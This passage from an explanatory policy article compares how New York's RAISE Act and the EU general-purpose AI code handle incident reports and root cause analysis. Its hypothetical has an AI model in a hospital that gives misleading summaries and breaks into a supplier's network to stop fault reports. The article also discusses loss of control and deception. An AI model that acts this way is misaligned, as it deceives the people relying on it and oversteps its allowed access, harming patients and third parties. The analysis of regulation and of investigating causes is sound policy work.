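New York's RAISE Act defines critical safety incidents the same way. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), shortens the deadline to 72 hours but requires the same brief report.

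New York's RAISE Act lets developers argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might claim that its model's unexpected behavior was such a factor, an argument that California's AB 316 largely rules out. But the office in charge of the RAISE Act can add reporting requirements, including for information gathered after an incident. It could therefore require developers to investigate causes without a new law.

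### Root causes in the EU code

The EU comes closest to requiring an explanation. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers of the most advanced models can follow it to meet their duties under the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code describes loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists misalignment and deception among the possible sources. Deception includes any behavior that systematically produces false beliefs in others, so it could cover the hospital model's misleading summaries as well as lies to a developer. Developers who sign the code must assess the risk of losing control before releasing a model.

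The code's deadlines for incident reports depend on consequences such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a serious cybersecurity breach, so loss of control alone doesn't trigger a report. In the careful-developer case, the break-in would probably count as a serious breach, and the developer would have to send a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved. It would then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

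Developers commit to investigating the causes of serious incidents, and the final report must contain "a root cause analysis". Compensating the patients wouldn't be enough to resolve the incident, because the developer would also have to assess and reduce the related risks. The code adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may make developers more willing to be frank, although a victim's lawyer would still want to read it.

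A developer could try to satisfy the code with a shallow analysis. The code requires a description of the model's harmful outputs and the factors that contributed to them. This requirement mentions the inputs and any failed safeguards, but not training or the model's aims. The careful developer could write that a stream of fault reports had led the model to break into the supplier's network, and that no safeguard had stopped it. That would be true but explain very little. A demanding regulator could reply that the model's aim was plainly one of the contributing factors.

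The developer has to report only what it knows, and it might not know how the model acquired its aim. But after the accident it would know which behavior to study. It could put copies of the model in a simulated hospital, send them the same stream of fault reports and change one condition at a time. If the copies stopped breaking in whenever they had another way to make the reports disappear, the developer would have good evidence of what the model was pursuing, even if it never found out which part of the training produced that aim.
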